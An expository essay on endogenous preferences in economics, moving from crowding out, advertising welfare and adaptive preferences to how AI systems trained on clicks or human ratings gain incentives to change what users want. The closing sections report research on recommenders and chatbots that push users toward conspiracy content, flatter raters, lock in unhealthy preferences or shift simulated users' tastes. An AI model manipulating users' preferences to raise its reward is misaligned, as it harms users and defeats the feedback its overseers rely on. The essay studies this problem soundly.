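Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish two ways in which an incentive can change what people want. A fine may bring out a person's selfish side while it is in force, or it may make the person more selfish even after it ends. They illustrate the difference with their own diet. Both ate more pasta after they moved to Italy. If they went back to potatoes or arepas when they returned home, their taste for pasta had depended on where they were. If they kept eating pasta, their preferences had changed for good.

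If a subsidy's harmful effect on people's motives is temporary, the government can undo it by withdrawing the subsidy, but a lasting effect may remain. Experiments are usually too short to show lasting change, and the best clue they offer is an effect that persists after the experimenter removes the incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found signs of lasting change in 18% of the studies they reviewed, though they say other explanations are usually possible.

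Hwang and Bowles developed a model in 2011 of how a subsidy could change a whole population's values over time. In the model, people are either contributors or selfish, and they sometimes switch type. They tend to copy whichever type earns more and whichever type seems more common, while schools, families and religious organisations turn some selfish people into contributors. A subsidy makes contributing pay better, but it also makes contributors look rarer, because onlookers suspect that people are contributing only for the money.

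For example, suppose 40% of people contribute at first, and a subsidy would raise this to 50% if everyone could still recognise a contributor. If the subsidy instead makes contributors seem a fifth less common than they are, the share settles at about 41%, and a government that judged the subsidy only by its effect on people's earnings would not know why it had done so little. These figures come from their equations with a weight of 0.2 on conformity, a 0.2 chance that schools and families convert a selfish person, and a subsidy that cuts the weighted cost of contributing from 0.225 to 0.2.

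### Rules that affect how well people know their own preferences

An incentive might also change how carefully people examine their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception* (Balzer and Young, 2025) studies a single person with a true type θ, such as the value of a car to a buyer. The buyer can spend mental effort κ to work out θ correctly. Otherwise, the buyer forms a quick and possibly wrong impression, π, and treats it as the truth. If the rule is strategy-proof, the buyer then honestly reports π.

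Whether the buyer pays attention depends on the rule. Balzer and Young define the *value of attention* as the buyer's average gain from acting on θ instead of π, and the buyer pays attention if this is at least κ. A rule that gives the same thing for every report makes the value of attention zero, since mistakes have no consequences. The value is greatest when the rule gives nothing for low reports and the full amount for high ones, because a small misjudgment can then decide between the two.

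One of their examples is a product that costs 1/4 to supply, with buyers whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Careless buyers overestimate, perceiving a value of θ as √θ, so something worth 0.36 to them seems worth 0.6. Total value is highest when all buyers with a true value above 1/4 buy, and only they do. If buyers are attentive, a price of 1/4 achieves this. If they are careless, the right price is 1/2, because a true value of 1/4 looks like 1/2.

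But a price of 1/2 gives careless buyers a reason to become careful. At any price P, careless buyers mistakenly buy when their true value is between P² and P, which loses them (P − P²)²/2 on average, or 1/32 at a price of 1/2. If attention costs less than 1/32, buyers become careful, and those with a true value between 1/4 and 1/2 stop buying, although they should buy. No price then achieves what the designer could achieve if buyers' carefulness were fixed. At a price of 1/4, careful buyers make the right choices but bear the cost of attention, and if that cost exceeds 9/512, buyers stay careless and too many of them buy.

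Both prices are strategy-proof, so strategy-proofness doesn't help the designer choose between them. A seller might prefer that buyers stay careless. Balzer and Young look at *hype*, which, with some probability, makes an inattentive buyer perceive the highest possible value. If buyers can't choose to pay attention, the seller takes so much of the gain from trade that buyers would rather avoid hype. If they can, the seller holds back because they might look more closely, and buyers may prefer some hype to none because it commits them to efficient purchases they might otherwise pass up.

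This model is easier to judge than a change in taste because it assumes that each person has a true type that enough effort will uncover. After a change in taste, the gambling viewer on Tuesday or the parent who now ranks the school in the brochure first may find, however long they reflect, that they really do want what they now choose.

### What the planner has to know and want

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data under one policy can't reliably predict the effects of another, because people change their expectations when the policy changes. For instance, firms may hire more after an unexpected rise in prices, but if a government raises prices deliberately to increase hiring, firms will come to expect it and the effect will fade. Economists responded by building models on what they thought policy could not change, including people's tastes.

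Crowding out extends the *Lucas critique* to those tastes. A planner who measures the German students' generosity without a bonus and assumes it is fixed will predict contributions of 62 under the high bonus, not the actual 53. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that governments should evaluate policies only by outcomes that would still be equilibria after allowing for crowding effects. In the model, this means treating λ, instead of v alone, as fixed. But they point out that policy may also change λ, for example if a government explains a fine well enough that people no longer resent it.

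Bowles and Hwang's planner can cope with changing motives because the planner knows λ, just as the designer in a dynamic mechanism knows the law of motion. When crowding out is severe, the planner has to know λ accurately. For a shortfall of 1, the subsidy should be 5 if λ is −0.8 and 10 if it is −0.9. λ also differs between people. Bowles and Hwang note that a planner who knew each citizen's λ could set a better subsidy for each one, but that governments generally lack this information and that using it might violate liberal norms. An AI system that knew its users well might have the information, but using it could still violate those norms.

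The planner also wants the citizens to do well, but some traditions that treat preferences as something to manage don't include that aim. Novikov lists five types of control over an organisation, including "motivational control (of preferences and interests)". He describes it as softer than restricting what people may do but harsher than controlling what they know. In this tradition, control is judged by how well it serves the principal's own goal. To change someone's behaviour, the principal must make up for what the person gives up, so if a worker's preferred action is worth 10 to her and the required one is worth 4, the principal must pay her at least 6 to switch. Like the naive planner's subsidy, this calculation assumes that the payment doesn't change how much she values either action.

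A principal who knew that an incentive changed people's motives could exploit this. Suppose a day-care centre makes a profit on late fees, and the fees make parents feel less guilty about being late. A planner who cared about the parents and staff would abolish the fees, but the centre would want to keep them. The more the fees weakened the parents' sense of duty, the more the centre would earn.

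## Which preferences should judge the outcome

When the auctioneer raises B's value from 8 to 12, B wins the auction and pays A's value of 10, gaining 2 by the new value and losing 2 by the old one. Economists call an outcome *efficient* when no other outcome has a higher total value, so whether this auction was efficient also depends on which of B's values counts.

How B's value rose might matter too. Suppose the auctioneer used *covert pressure* through an assistant that B consults every day. For a month, the assistant dropped remarks that made the item seem indispensable, and B never noticed. Or suppose the auctioneer offered an *informative trial*, in which B borrowed the item for a week and found that it did more than expected. The bids, the winner and the price are the same in both cases. Five standards for judging the outcome give different answers.

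| Standard | After covert pressure | After an informative trial |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | B loses 2; inefficient | B loses 2; inefficient |
| Influenced preferences | B gains 2; efficient | B gains 2; efficient |
| Agreement of both | No verdict | No verdict |
| Preferences B would endorse on reflection | Depends on what B thinks after finding out | B gains 2; efficient |
| How the change came about | Use the 8: B loses 2; inefficient | Use the 12: B gains 2; efficient |

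### Before or after

The main reason to trust people's initial preferences is that the designer did not shape them. If the outcome is judged by the 8 at which B initially valued the item, the auctioneer cannot win B's approval by changing what B wants.

Taken literally, though, this standard would rule out much of education. A child who has never enjoyed a poem may put no value on being able to, so by the child's initial preferences, good literature teaching is a waste of time. The standard even counts against the trial, although B's 8 was just an underestimate.

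Part of the answer is to ask whether B would have wanted the trial beforehand, instead of how much B valued the item then. Suppose again that the item is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12 to B. Without a trial, B bids 8 and loses to A, who bids 10. With a trial, B still loses if the value turns out to be 4, but if it is 12, B wins, pays 10 and gains 2. By B's initial preferences, the trial is therefore worth 1 on average, and it raises the average total value from 10 to 11. By the same test, B would refuse the covert pressure, which can only lead to paying 10 for something worth 8.

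This works for changes in what people know. It doesn't help the child, who has no prior wish to acquire a taste for poetry, or people who have no initial preferences at all. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, describe a planner who can build a low-carbon district around electric cars or around public transport. They cite evidence that people who move from a city with good public transport to a car-dependent one keep their habits and own fewer cars. Whatever the planner does, including leaving the streets as they are, will therefore shape what residents want, and many of the future residents haven't been born yet.

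For them, influenced preferences seem the better guide, because those are the preferences of the people who will live with the result. The same is true of B, who now owns the item and values it at 12. It would be odd to call B's purchase a bad one because of what B thought a month ago.

But a designer who only has to satisfy influenced preferences can do so by indoctrinating people. Mattauch and Hepburn write that if policies change preferences, "they shape the scale by which they are to be evaluated." A strategy-proof rule that always picks the outcome with the highest total reported value is efficient when judged by the influenced preferences, whatever the designer did beforehand, so its efficiency is no reason to trust the designer.

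A defender can reply that influenced preferences should decide who gets the item now, even if we don't count the new desire itself as a benefit. Once B values the item at 12, giving it to B does more good than giving it to A, but it doesn't follow that raising B's value did any good. To judge that, we have to compare the world with and without the campaign, as economists who study advertising have tried to do.

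### The dispute over advertising

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, assumed that advertising changes consumers' tastes, and concluded that there is too much advertising in a wide range of circumstances, even when judged by the tastes people have after seeing it. Bagwell (2003) explains the argument in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*.

A firm makes lamps at a cost of 4 each. A hundred people value a lamp at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 8, so the most profitable price is 6, and 25 people buy. A campaign then raises everybody's value by a quarter, so the values run from 0 to 10. The most profitable price is now 7, and 30 people buy. The firm's profit before paying for the campaign rises from 50 to 90, so it will spend up to 40 on the campaign.

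| Tastes used | Buyers' gain without the campaign | Buyers' gain with the campaign | Highest cost at which the campaign raises total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes for both | 25 | −6 | 9 |
| Later tastes for both | 68.75 | 45 | 16.25 |
| Each situation by its own tastes | 25 | 45 | 60 |

If the campaign costs 30, the firm gains 10 by running it. But total value falls by 21 if we use initial tastes throughout, and by 13.75 if we use later tastes throughout. The firm gains while total value falls mainly because the 25 original buyers each pay 1 more, which transfers money to the firm without adding to the total.

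Dixit and Norman's result about small campaigns has the same logic. They use the same tastes to judge the outcomes with and without the campaign, and find that a small campaign that raises the price can be profitable without being worthwhile, whichever tastes they use. The result depends on the price rising, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence that advertising raises prices. The case against advertising can be stronger when there are several firms, because they spend money taking customers from one another, and there may be too much advertising even when prices fall.

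Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on Dixit and Norman's article, points out that their calculation assumes the original buyers are also the people who will want the product most after the campaign. That assumption fails in the auction, where moving the item from A to B creates a gain of 2 by the influenced values, which the calculation ignores. Bagwell cites another comment on the article under the same title, by Fisher and McGowan (1979), for the idea that consumers may value the social prestige an advertisement gives a product. If they do, the 25 original buyers enjoy their lamps more than before, by 43.75 in total, and the bottom row of the table is the right one. By that row, the firm may advertise too little, because it will refuse to pay 50 for a campaign that is worth 60.

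*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) gave this reply a formal basis. The paper treats an advertisement as something people consume along with the product, like a shade that goes with a lamp, and assumes that people have stable "metautility functions" that cover both. In this model nobody's tastes change, so economists can add up gains and losses in the usual way.

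Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that advertisements can also complement a product by making people unhappy with what they already have. Suppose the campaign makes going without the item feel like a loss of 4 to B, while the item itself is still worth 8. B will now pay up to 12, 8 for the item and 4 to avoid feeling deprived. B wins, pays 10, and is 2 worse off than before the campaign. If the campaign had instead made the item more enjoyable, B would also bid 12 but would be 2 better off. The auctioneer cannot distinguish these cases, because a bid reflects only the difference between having the item and not having it.

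Quiggin uses Becker and Murphy's model to test advertisements by asking whether people would pay for them or would have to be paid to watch them. He concludes that most of what we call advertising fails. The test works well for advertisements people can anticipate, but B could not have named a price for pressure B never noticed.

The bottom row also needs a common scale for satisfaction under different tastes. *Persuasive Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Erfle, 1992) describes the usual dilemma that advertising appears to change tastes, but economists cannot calculate its effect on welfare if it does. *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to resolve this. One is to assume that the strength of a person's satisfaction is meaningful even when tastes differ, and the other is to assume that people have a "meta-preference"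 that ranks the tastes themselves.

### When both sets of preferences agree

Dixit and Norman's conclusion about the lamps is persuasive because it holds under both the old tastes and the new ones. If both rank one outcome above another, we don't have to decide which tastes are the person's real ones.

*Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (Steedman, 2011) gives a case in which judging by old or new tastes must lead to the same conclusion. In a version with numbers, A has 10 sacks of potatoes and B has 20 coins. B thinks a sack is worth one coin, so A sells 4 sacks for 4 coins, leaving B with 4 sacks and 16 coins. If A instead spends a sack on a campaign that makes B willing to pay 2 coins a sack, and then sells 3 sacks for 6 coins, B ends up with 3 sacks and 14 coins. B has less of both, so B is worse off by the old tastes, the new ones, or any others by which more is better.

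The two verdicts are also likely to agree when influence is slight. In the lamp example, the verdicts on the campaign differ by 7.25. If the campaign had raised values by 2.5% instead of 25%, the verdicts would have differed by only about 0.09.

When influence is large enough to change who wins, the standard often permits nothing. B's purchase at 10 is a loss by one of B's values and a gain by the other, whether the trial or the covert pressure influenced B. Requiring both values to favour an action rules out even the trial, while forbidding only what both values condemn allows the covert pressure. A sensible compromise might be to require agreement only for influence that people haven't asked for, which would allow the trial.

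A strategy-proof rule is efficient by this standard if the same outcome has the highest total value before and after the influence. If B's value rises only to 9.9, the auction is still efficient, because A should win by either set of values. But A pays 1.9 more than before, so an efficient outcome can leave a bidder worse off by both sets of values.

### Fixed tastes beneath the changing ones

Much earlier, Stigler and Becker (1977) had proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes as constant over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. In their theory, people combine market goods with time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who has listened to a lot of good music gets more enjoyment from an hour of it. This lowers the effective price of enjoyment,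 so the person consumes more of it, with no change in taste.

Heroin works the other way, because each use lowers the amount of euphoria that later doses produce. Users then need more heroin to get the same euphoria. If this hardly reduces how much euphoria they seek, they take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

In the theory's simplest treatment of advertising, x units of a product give a household g·x units of what it really wants, and advertising raises g. Suppose B values each unit of enjoyment at 2. B first expects 4 units from the item and bids 8. After the campaign, B expects 6 units and bids 12, though B's taste for enjoyment has not changed.

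The fixed-type assumption holds again if B's type θ is the fixed taste for enjoyment and the campaign c is part of the outcome, so that an outcome is a pair (c, x) of a campaign and an allocation. B's type then exists before the auction and the designer can't change it, so the type B reports can also be used to judge the result. In principle, a designer could ask B in advance to rank these pairs, and a strategy-proof rule would give B no reason to lie about which campaigns B would like to receive.

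An ordinary auctioneer asks for a bid only after the campaign and learns that 2 × g is 12. The theory doesn't settle whether B is right about g. Stigler and Becker say that advertising produces knowledge, "whether real or fancied", and that a household may believe in its greater gains "correctly or incorrectly". The item gives B 6 units of enjoyment after the trial, but after the covert pressure it may give B 6 or only 4, and B bids 12 either way.

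That hardly matters for predicting what people buy, which is Stigler and Becker's main purpose. They defend stable tastes as the more productive assumption and say it cannot be proved directly. Mattauch and colleagues note that in their climate model a change in preferences is formally equivalent to a change in the inputs to fixed ones. Redescribing B's change of taste in this way therefore can't settle whether the change was good for B. It also doesn't help the viewer who on Monday doesn't want to become a fan of gambling streams. A single fixed taste assigns only one value to watching a stream on Tuesday, but she values it at 0 on Monday and at 10 once Tuesday comes.

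### What people would endorse

If B might be wrong about the item, the obvious remedy is to ask what B would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. Steedman cites the philosopher James Griffin, who argued in 1986 that it is more valuable to satisfy well-informed preferences than ill-informed ones. Under this standard, the trial is acceptable and B remains the judge. To apply it to the covert pressure, the auctioneer would have to tell B what the assistant had been doing. If B's value then fell back to 8, the purchase would be a mistake.

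B might instead be unbothered and still value the item at 12, because the pressure has made B genuinely fond of it. By this standard, B has gained 2. This result is uncomfortable because a sufficiently thorough influencer would change what B endorses as well as what B wants. The assistant that applied the pressure may also help B think it over.

One reply is to ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome. Mattauch and Hepburn doubt that this will work well for large policies. People may have no view about how a new kind of city should change them, or may not realise that it will, and nobody can ask people not yet born. Another idea is to look for *fundamental preferences*, such as a wish for comfort, reliability and privacy in travel, which stay the same while opinions about cars and trams change. Mattauch and Hepburn find this promising, but a planner can't use a general wish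 for comfort to decide where to put a tram line, and over a century even fundamental preferences may change.

People may also give different answers at different times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he later changes his mind. B could do something similar by telling an agent to bid 8 and ignore any later calls. Reflection doesn't settle whether the agent should obey those calls, since B may have thought carefully both times.

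Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that people give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. If B's later value of 12 has weight w and the earlier value of 8 has weight 1 − w, the item is worth 8(1 − w) + 12w, which is more than 10 when w is above a half. For the viewer's Tuesday, two gambling streams beat two documentaries only if the later self's weight is above 0.8.

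Such weights work better for people planning their own lives than for a designer who can set how strongly the later self feels. If the auctioneer raises B's value to 1,000, even a weight of 1% on the later B makes the item worth almost 18, so B should apparently be glad to pay 10. The designer would have to limit how much intensity counts, or give no weight to selves it has created on purpose.

People sometimes choose to change their own preferences. In a theory that the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021, people adopt outlooks that shape how they judge their experiences, and they differ in how much weight they give to their present outlook and to the one they expect to have. If B takes piano lessons in order to love the piano, B's initial preferences include a wish for the change, and this is perhaps the easiest case for accepting the new value. But people also choose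 to like what they expect to get anyway, as when a voter who expects a budget of 30 decides that 30 is fine.

If we judge the outcome by the preferences people would endorse on reflection, a strategy-proof rule is efficient when their reports match those preferences. Strategy-proofness gives people a reason to report what they want now, but not to reflect on it first.

### How the change came about

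Steedman also cites the economist Michael McPherson, who argued in 1987 that if a person could have had different preferences, we need to ask how the actual ones arose. A standard based on this question would use B's 12 after the trial and B's 8 after the covert pressure. It permits education but not indoctrination, and a designer can't satisfy it just by making the influence stronger.

One defence of it comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, who wrote in the same year that people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. He concluded that persuasive advertising overrides consumers' autonomy. But Steedman notes that people who go to a play, a sermon or a lecture may be glad to be persuaded.

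The distinction is often hard to make. A seller may offer a trial purely for profit, and no product description can be complete, so critics have to say which omissions matter. Steedman also raises the case of an advertisement that falsely claims a product is in fashion. If enough people believe the claim, it becomes true, and a buyer who checked it afterwards would find nothing wrong.

Bad methods can also produce preferences worth having. Someone whose parents forced them to practise the piano may love it at 40, and it would be wrong to judge the value of their concert tickets by the tastes they had as a resentful nine-year-old. The test is more useful for identifying what the designer did wrong than for measuring what the person's life is now worth to them. In the auction, it implies that nobody can tell from the bids alone whether the outcome is efficient, because with the same bids of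 10 and 12 the answer depends on how the bidders came to have their preferences.

The test is also hard to apply when nobody did anything to change the preference. Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to fit their options *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, the fox adjusts unconsciously rather than by deliberate decision. Mattauch and Hepburn attribute a related worry to the economist Amartya Sen, that severely deprived people may adapt and report being happy. Suppose a village has never had a bus, and most residents have stopped wanting one. If the council holds a median vote on the bus budget, most residents will honestly report figures near zero, so the budget will be near zero.

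Calling someone's preferences adaptive can be disrespectful. Critics object that it treats poor people, and especially women in traditional communities, as dupes, when many know exactly what they have given up and made the best bargain they could. Adapting can also be sensible, as when someone who loses their sight comes to love the radio. An official who replaced people's reports with what they would supposedly want in better circumstances could justify almost any decision.

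A better use of the idea is to criticise people's options without overruling their choices. Sen's *capability approach* evaluates the combinations of things a person is able to do and be. These resemble the menu each person faces under a strategy-proof rule. Someone can accept that the villagers honestly want no bus and still object that they have had so little to choose from. A rule can be efficient according to the preferences everyone reports and still offer people poor menus.

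But comparing menus also requires values. According to Mattauch and Hepburn, if officials use a single scale for everyone, they have to decide for people which abilities matter. If each person's own valuation counts, the approach goes back to satisfying preferences, which may be adaptive. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead lists the areas of life in which everyone should be able to achieve a basic minimum, and refuses to add them up. A village that can afford either a bus or a clinic would still need another way to choose.

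## Why AI systems trained on human responses can gain by changing preferences

An AI system can end up changing what people want even though nobody planned it. By contrast, the auctioneer who worked on B had a plan, as would a day-care centre that kept its late fees because they eased parents' guilt. Developers train many recommenders and chatbots by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score often comes from people's responses, such as clicks, viewing time or a thumbs-up.

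People's responses to an AI system depend on what they want, which depends partly on what the system has shown them. A system trained on those responses can therefore raise its score by getting better at giving people what they already want, or by leading them to want things that are easier to provide. Training rewards both equally because a click counts the same in either case.

### Preferences as part of the environment

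Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the world is in a state s and the system takes an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function gives the step a score. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is the *horizon*.

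Their *dynamic-reward* version adds the person's preferences, θ, which can change just as the state does. One transition function covers both:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the person's next preferences are θ′, given the current state, the current preferences and the system's action. It includes a law of motion for preferences, like the one in dynamic mechanism design. The designer of a dynamic mechanism has to know that law to calculate payments, but a system in training can discover by trial and error which actions are rewarded.

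The score also depends on preferences. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a person with preferences θ would give that step, so the same person may score the same step differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and moods as well, since methods that infer what people want from what they do can't cleanly separate them from preferences. For example, such a method might infer from a weak chess player's mistakes that the player wants to lose.

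The model does not specify which θ should score a step. Treating θ as part of the state and using a single reward function doesn't avoid the question. Either each step gets the score the person would give it at the time, which is only one possible answer, or the question remains open. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score every possible history, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process. As with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, this rewriting is always possible but doesn't help anyone decide how to score the histories.

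In this model, influence means making preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had always done nothing (the no-influence baseline). An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every policy that maximises it does this. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect of maximising the objective. Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which an incentive exists only if the system could get a different score by setting θ separately from everything else it does. The broad definition is more useful here because the effect on the person is the same whether or not the change in their preferences raised the score.

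### Pushing Bob towards conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can push him towards conspiracy content or do nothing. A push makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing lets him go back to his usual self. His usual self scores a push at −100 and doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores a push at 100 and doing nothing at −100.

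Suppose the system's score for each step is the one Bob gives at the time.

| Steps | Total if the system never pushes | Total if it always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Pushing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only over three or more steps, because the first push scores 110 less than doing nothing and each later one scores 90 more. If the developers instead let the system run indefinitely with a discount factor δ, pushing scores higher once δ is above 0.55.

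The designer of a dynamic pivot mechanism maximises the same kind of total and would also push Bob, whose best strategy would still be to report honestly.

If we score every step by Bob's usual preferences, the best policy is never to push him, but if we score every step by the preferences he would have as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is always to push him. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have.

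Giving the first push a score lower than −100 doesn't fix the original total, because the conspiracy theorist can raise his own scores in response. A defender of that total might say that if Bob really hated the idea of being converted, he would score the first push low enough to outweigh everything that followed. Over ten steps, any score below −800 would do. But if Bob's usual self says −801, the conspiracy theorist can make pushing win again by saying 101 instead of 100, and neither has a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between one person's different selves. A strategy-proof rule prevents such exaggeration between bidders, but simply adding up Bob's scores does not prevent it between his selves.

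The same numbers also fit a case in which the influence looks welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she feels energised, scores a nudge at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she won't feel like it. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, although others would call that paternalistic. The states, scores and transitions are identical in the two cases, so an objective that uses only these can't be right about both if they call for different actions. The auction had the same problem, because covert pressure and an informative trial led to the same bids.

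Developers could add whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana to the model. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that developers could identify and measure everything relevant across all the situations in which a general-purpose system is used. Their doubt seems right for a social media feed, where any choice of content will influence people's hobbies or politics a little.

A system that maximises the scores a person gives at each step can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another of their examples, a person starts with preferences that score doing nothing at 5 and a push at 0. After a push, the scores are 25 and 20, so the person is easier to please but still prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while two pushes followed by doing nothing earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Yet under the initial preferences, doing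 nothing throughout scores 15 and the plan with pushes scores 5, and under the changed preferences they score 75 and 65. A system trained in this way can therefore choose a plan that the old and new preferences both rank lower, even though agreement between them seemed the safest standard for judging an outcome.

### Why a short horizon is not a safe one

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about long horizons. It covers models with finitely many states and actions, no chance events, and only two possible sets of preferences, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the system takes some available influencing action. The change is permanent. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average score per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and preferences θ, when the person's preferences at each step provide the score. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the change.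 If some policy π and some ε above zero satisfy

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the preferences, then for a long enough horizon every policy with the highest total score changes them.

In words, if the system can eventually earn more reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile. Changing the person's preferences takes a fixed number of steps and gives up a fixed amount of reward, while the gain keeps growing with the horizon. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers whenever the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem is about the highest-scoring policy, which training may not find.

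Shortening the horizon can reduce a system's influence on preferences in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system trained over fewer steps can't learn them. Other kinds are still possible, but the system would earn more reward by using the time for something else, as with Bob when there are only two steps.

But a system with a short horizon can also overlook the later harm of its influence. Clickbait earns a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. Suppose a reader who trusts the site gives ordinary news a score of 5 and clickbait 8, but gives everything a score of 1 in the step after seeing clickbait. A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by anything else scores 9 in total, while news followed by clickbait scores 13, so the system shows news first and clickbait second. If it makes a new two-step plan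 at every step, it never shows clickbait, because each new plan starts with news. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Lengthening the horizon to remove the incentive for clickbait may create an incentive for slower influence, such as encouraging an addictive habit. Influence can also be worthwhile only over a middle range of horizons. In one constructed example, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off. Influence gives more total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

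Developers may not know how long their system's horizon is. Most recommenders in use choose each item separately, without reinforcement learning, and so appear to look only one step ahead. Retraining may give some of them a longer horizon. In 2016, for example, YouTube chose videos by how long it predicted the whole viewing session would last. When developers retrain such a system on the sessions that followed its choices, those sessions already contain the effects of its later recommendations, so its next predictions account for them. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining amounts to a standard method of reinforcement learning, and that with accurate predictions it arrives at the policy that is best over the whole session. They add that the effect may be weaker in practice because predictions are noisy, people's tastes change for other reasons, and platforms adjust the results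 to add variety.

### Whose preferences current training methods serve

Developers rarely decide which of a person's successive preferences their system should satisfy, but the way they collect scores decides it for them.

| Training method | Preferences that score each step | Highest-scoring policy with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | Those he has at that step, θₜ | Push, if there are more than two steps |
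| Chatbot trained on ratings of finished answers | Those he has at the end, θ_H | Push, even if there is only one step |
| Scoring model learned once, then optimised | Those he had at the start, θ₀ | Do nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist |

The first row is the case already worked through, since a click reflects what someone wants at the moment of clicking.

The second row describes *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. A rater reads a whole answer before judging it, and by then the answer may already have influenced the rater through flattery or by leaving out unwelcome facts. If Bob rated the system only after a push had made him a conspiracy theorist, he would give it 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Initial preferences don't count, so this objective gives the system the most freedom to influence people.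 Carroll and colleagues admit that it is a stretch to describe a rater's preferences as changing with every word of an answer. If we treat each answer as a single action, the same training looks like a one-step objective, which can still reward flattery.

Training on human responses assumes a mathematical model of how people choose between examples. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies deliberately influencing raters so that their preferences fit the model better.

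Even in the third row, which looks safest because the system ignores later preferences, training may lead a system to influence what a user wants. Suppose developers learn what a user wants, build a scoring model from it, and train a therapy chatbot to score well on that model over long conversations. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if the user would soon have questioned them.

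Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developers build the scoring model, the highest-scoring policy keeps pushing him toward conspiracy theories. If he lost interest on his own, the policy would push him back, against what he now wanted. Rebuilding the scoring model every few months might not help, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist each time and would say he wanted the pushing to continue.

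An AI system can also change a person's initial preferences by serving them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He won't pursue it on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he loses the ambition and hates the life, rating every later step −10. His initial preferences still imply that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one.

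These matches between methods and preferences hold exactly only if the system has enough information to work out a person's current preferences, different people's preferences change according to the same law, and training covers the range of people the system will meet. Otherwise the score mixes the preferences of many people at many times, in proportions that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues think such a mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance. They compare eight possible objectives, including these three, and find fault with all of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, likewise concludes that the aim of alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

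### Experiments with simulated recommenders

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which predates the dynamic-reward model, considers a recommender that its developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender could improve by learning more about its users, as the developers intend, or by changing who its users are or what they like. The paper calls the second *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive for such a shift is *hidden* if the system doesn't act on it. The system can start to act on a hidden incentive when developers change the learning algorithm or the training routine, perhaps for unrelated reasons. The retrained video recommender may be an example, since each individual choice accounts only for the next step.

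*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested the idea by using ordinary *Q-learning* to recommend media to simulated users. Q-learning estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The algorithm learned to recommend content that shifted the users' preferences. The paper also argues that remedies for similar kinds of tampering, such as a system interfering with its own reward, don't apply to tampering with users.

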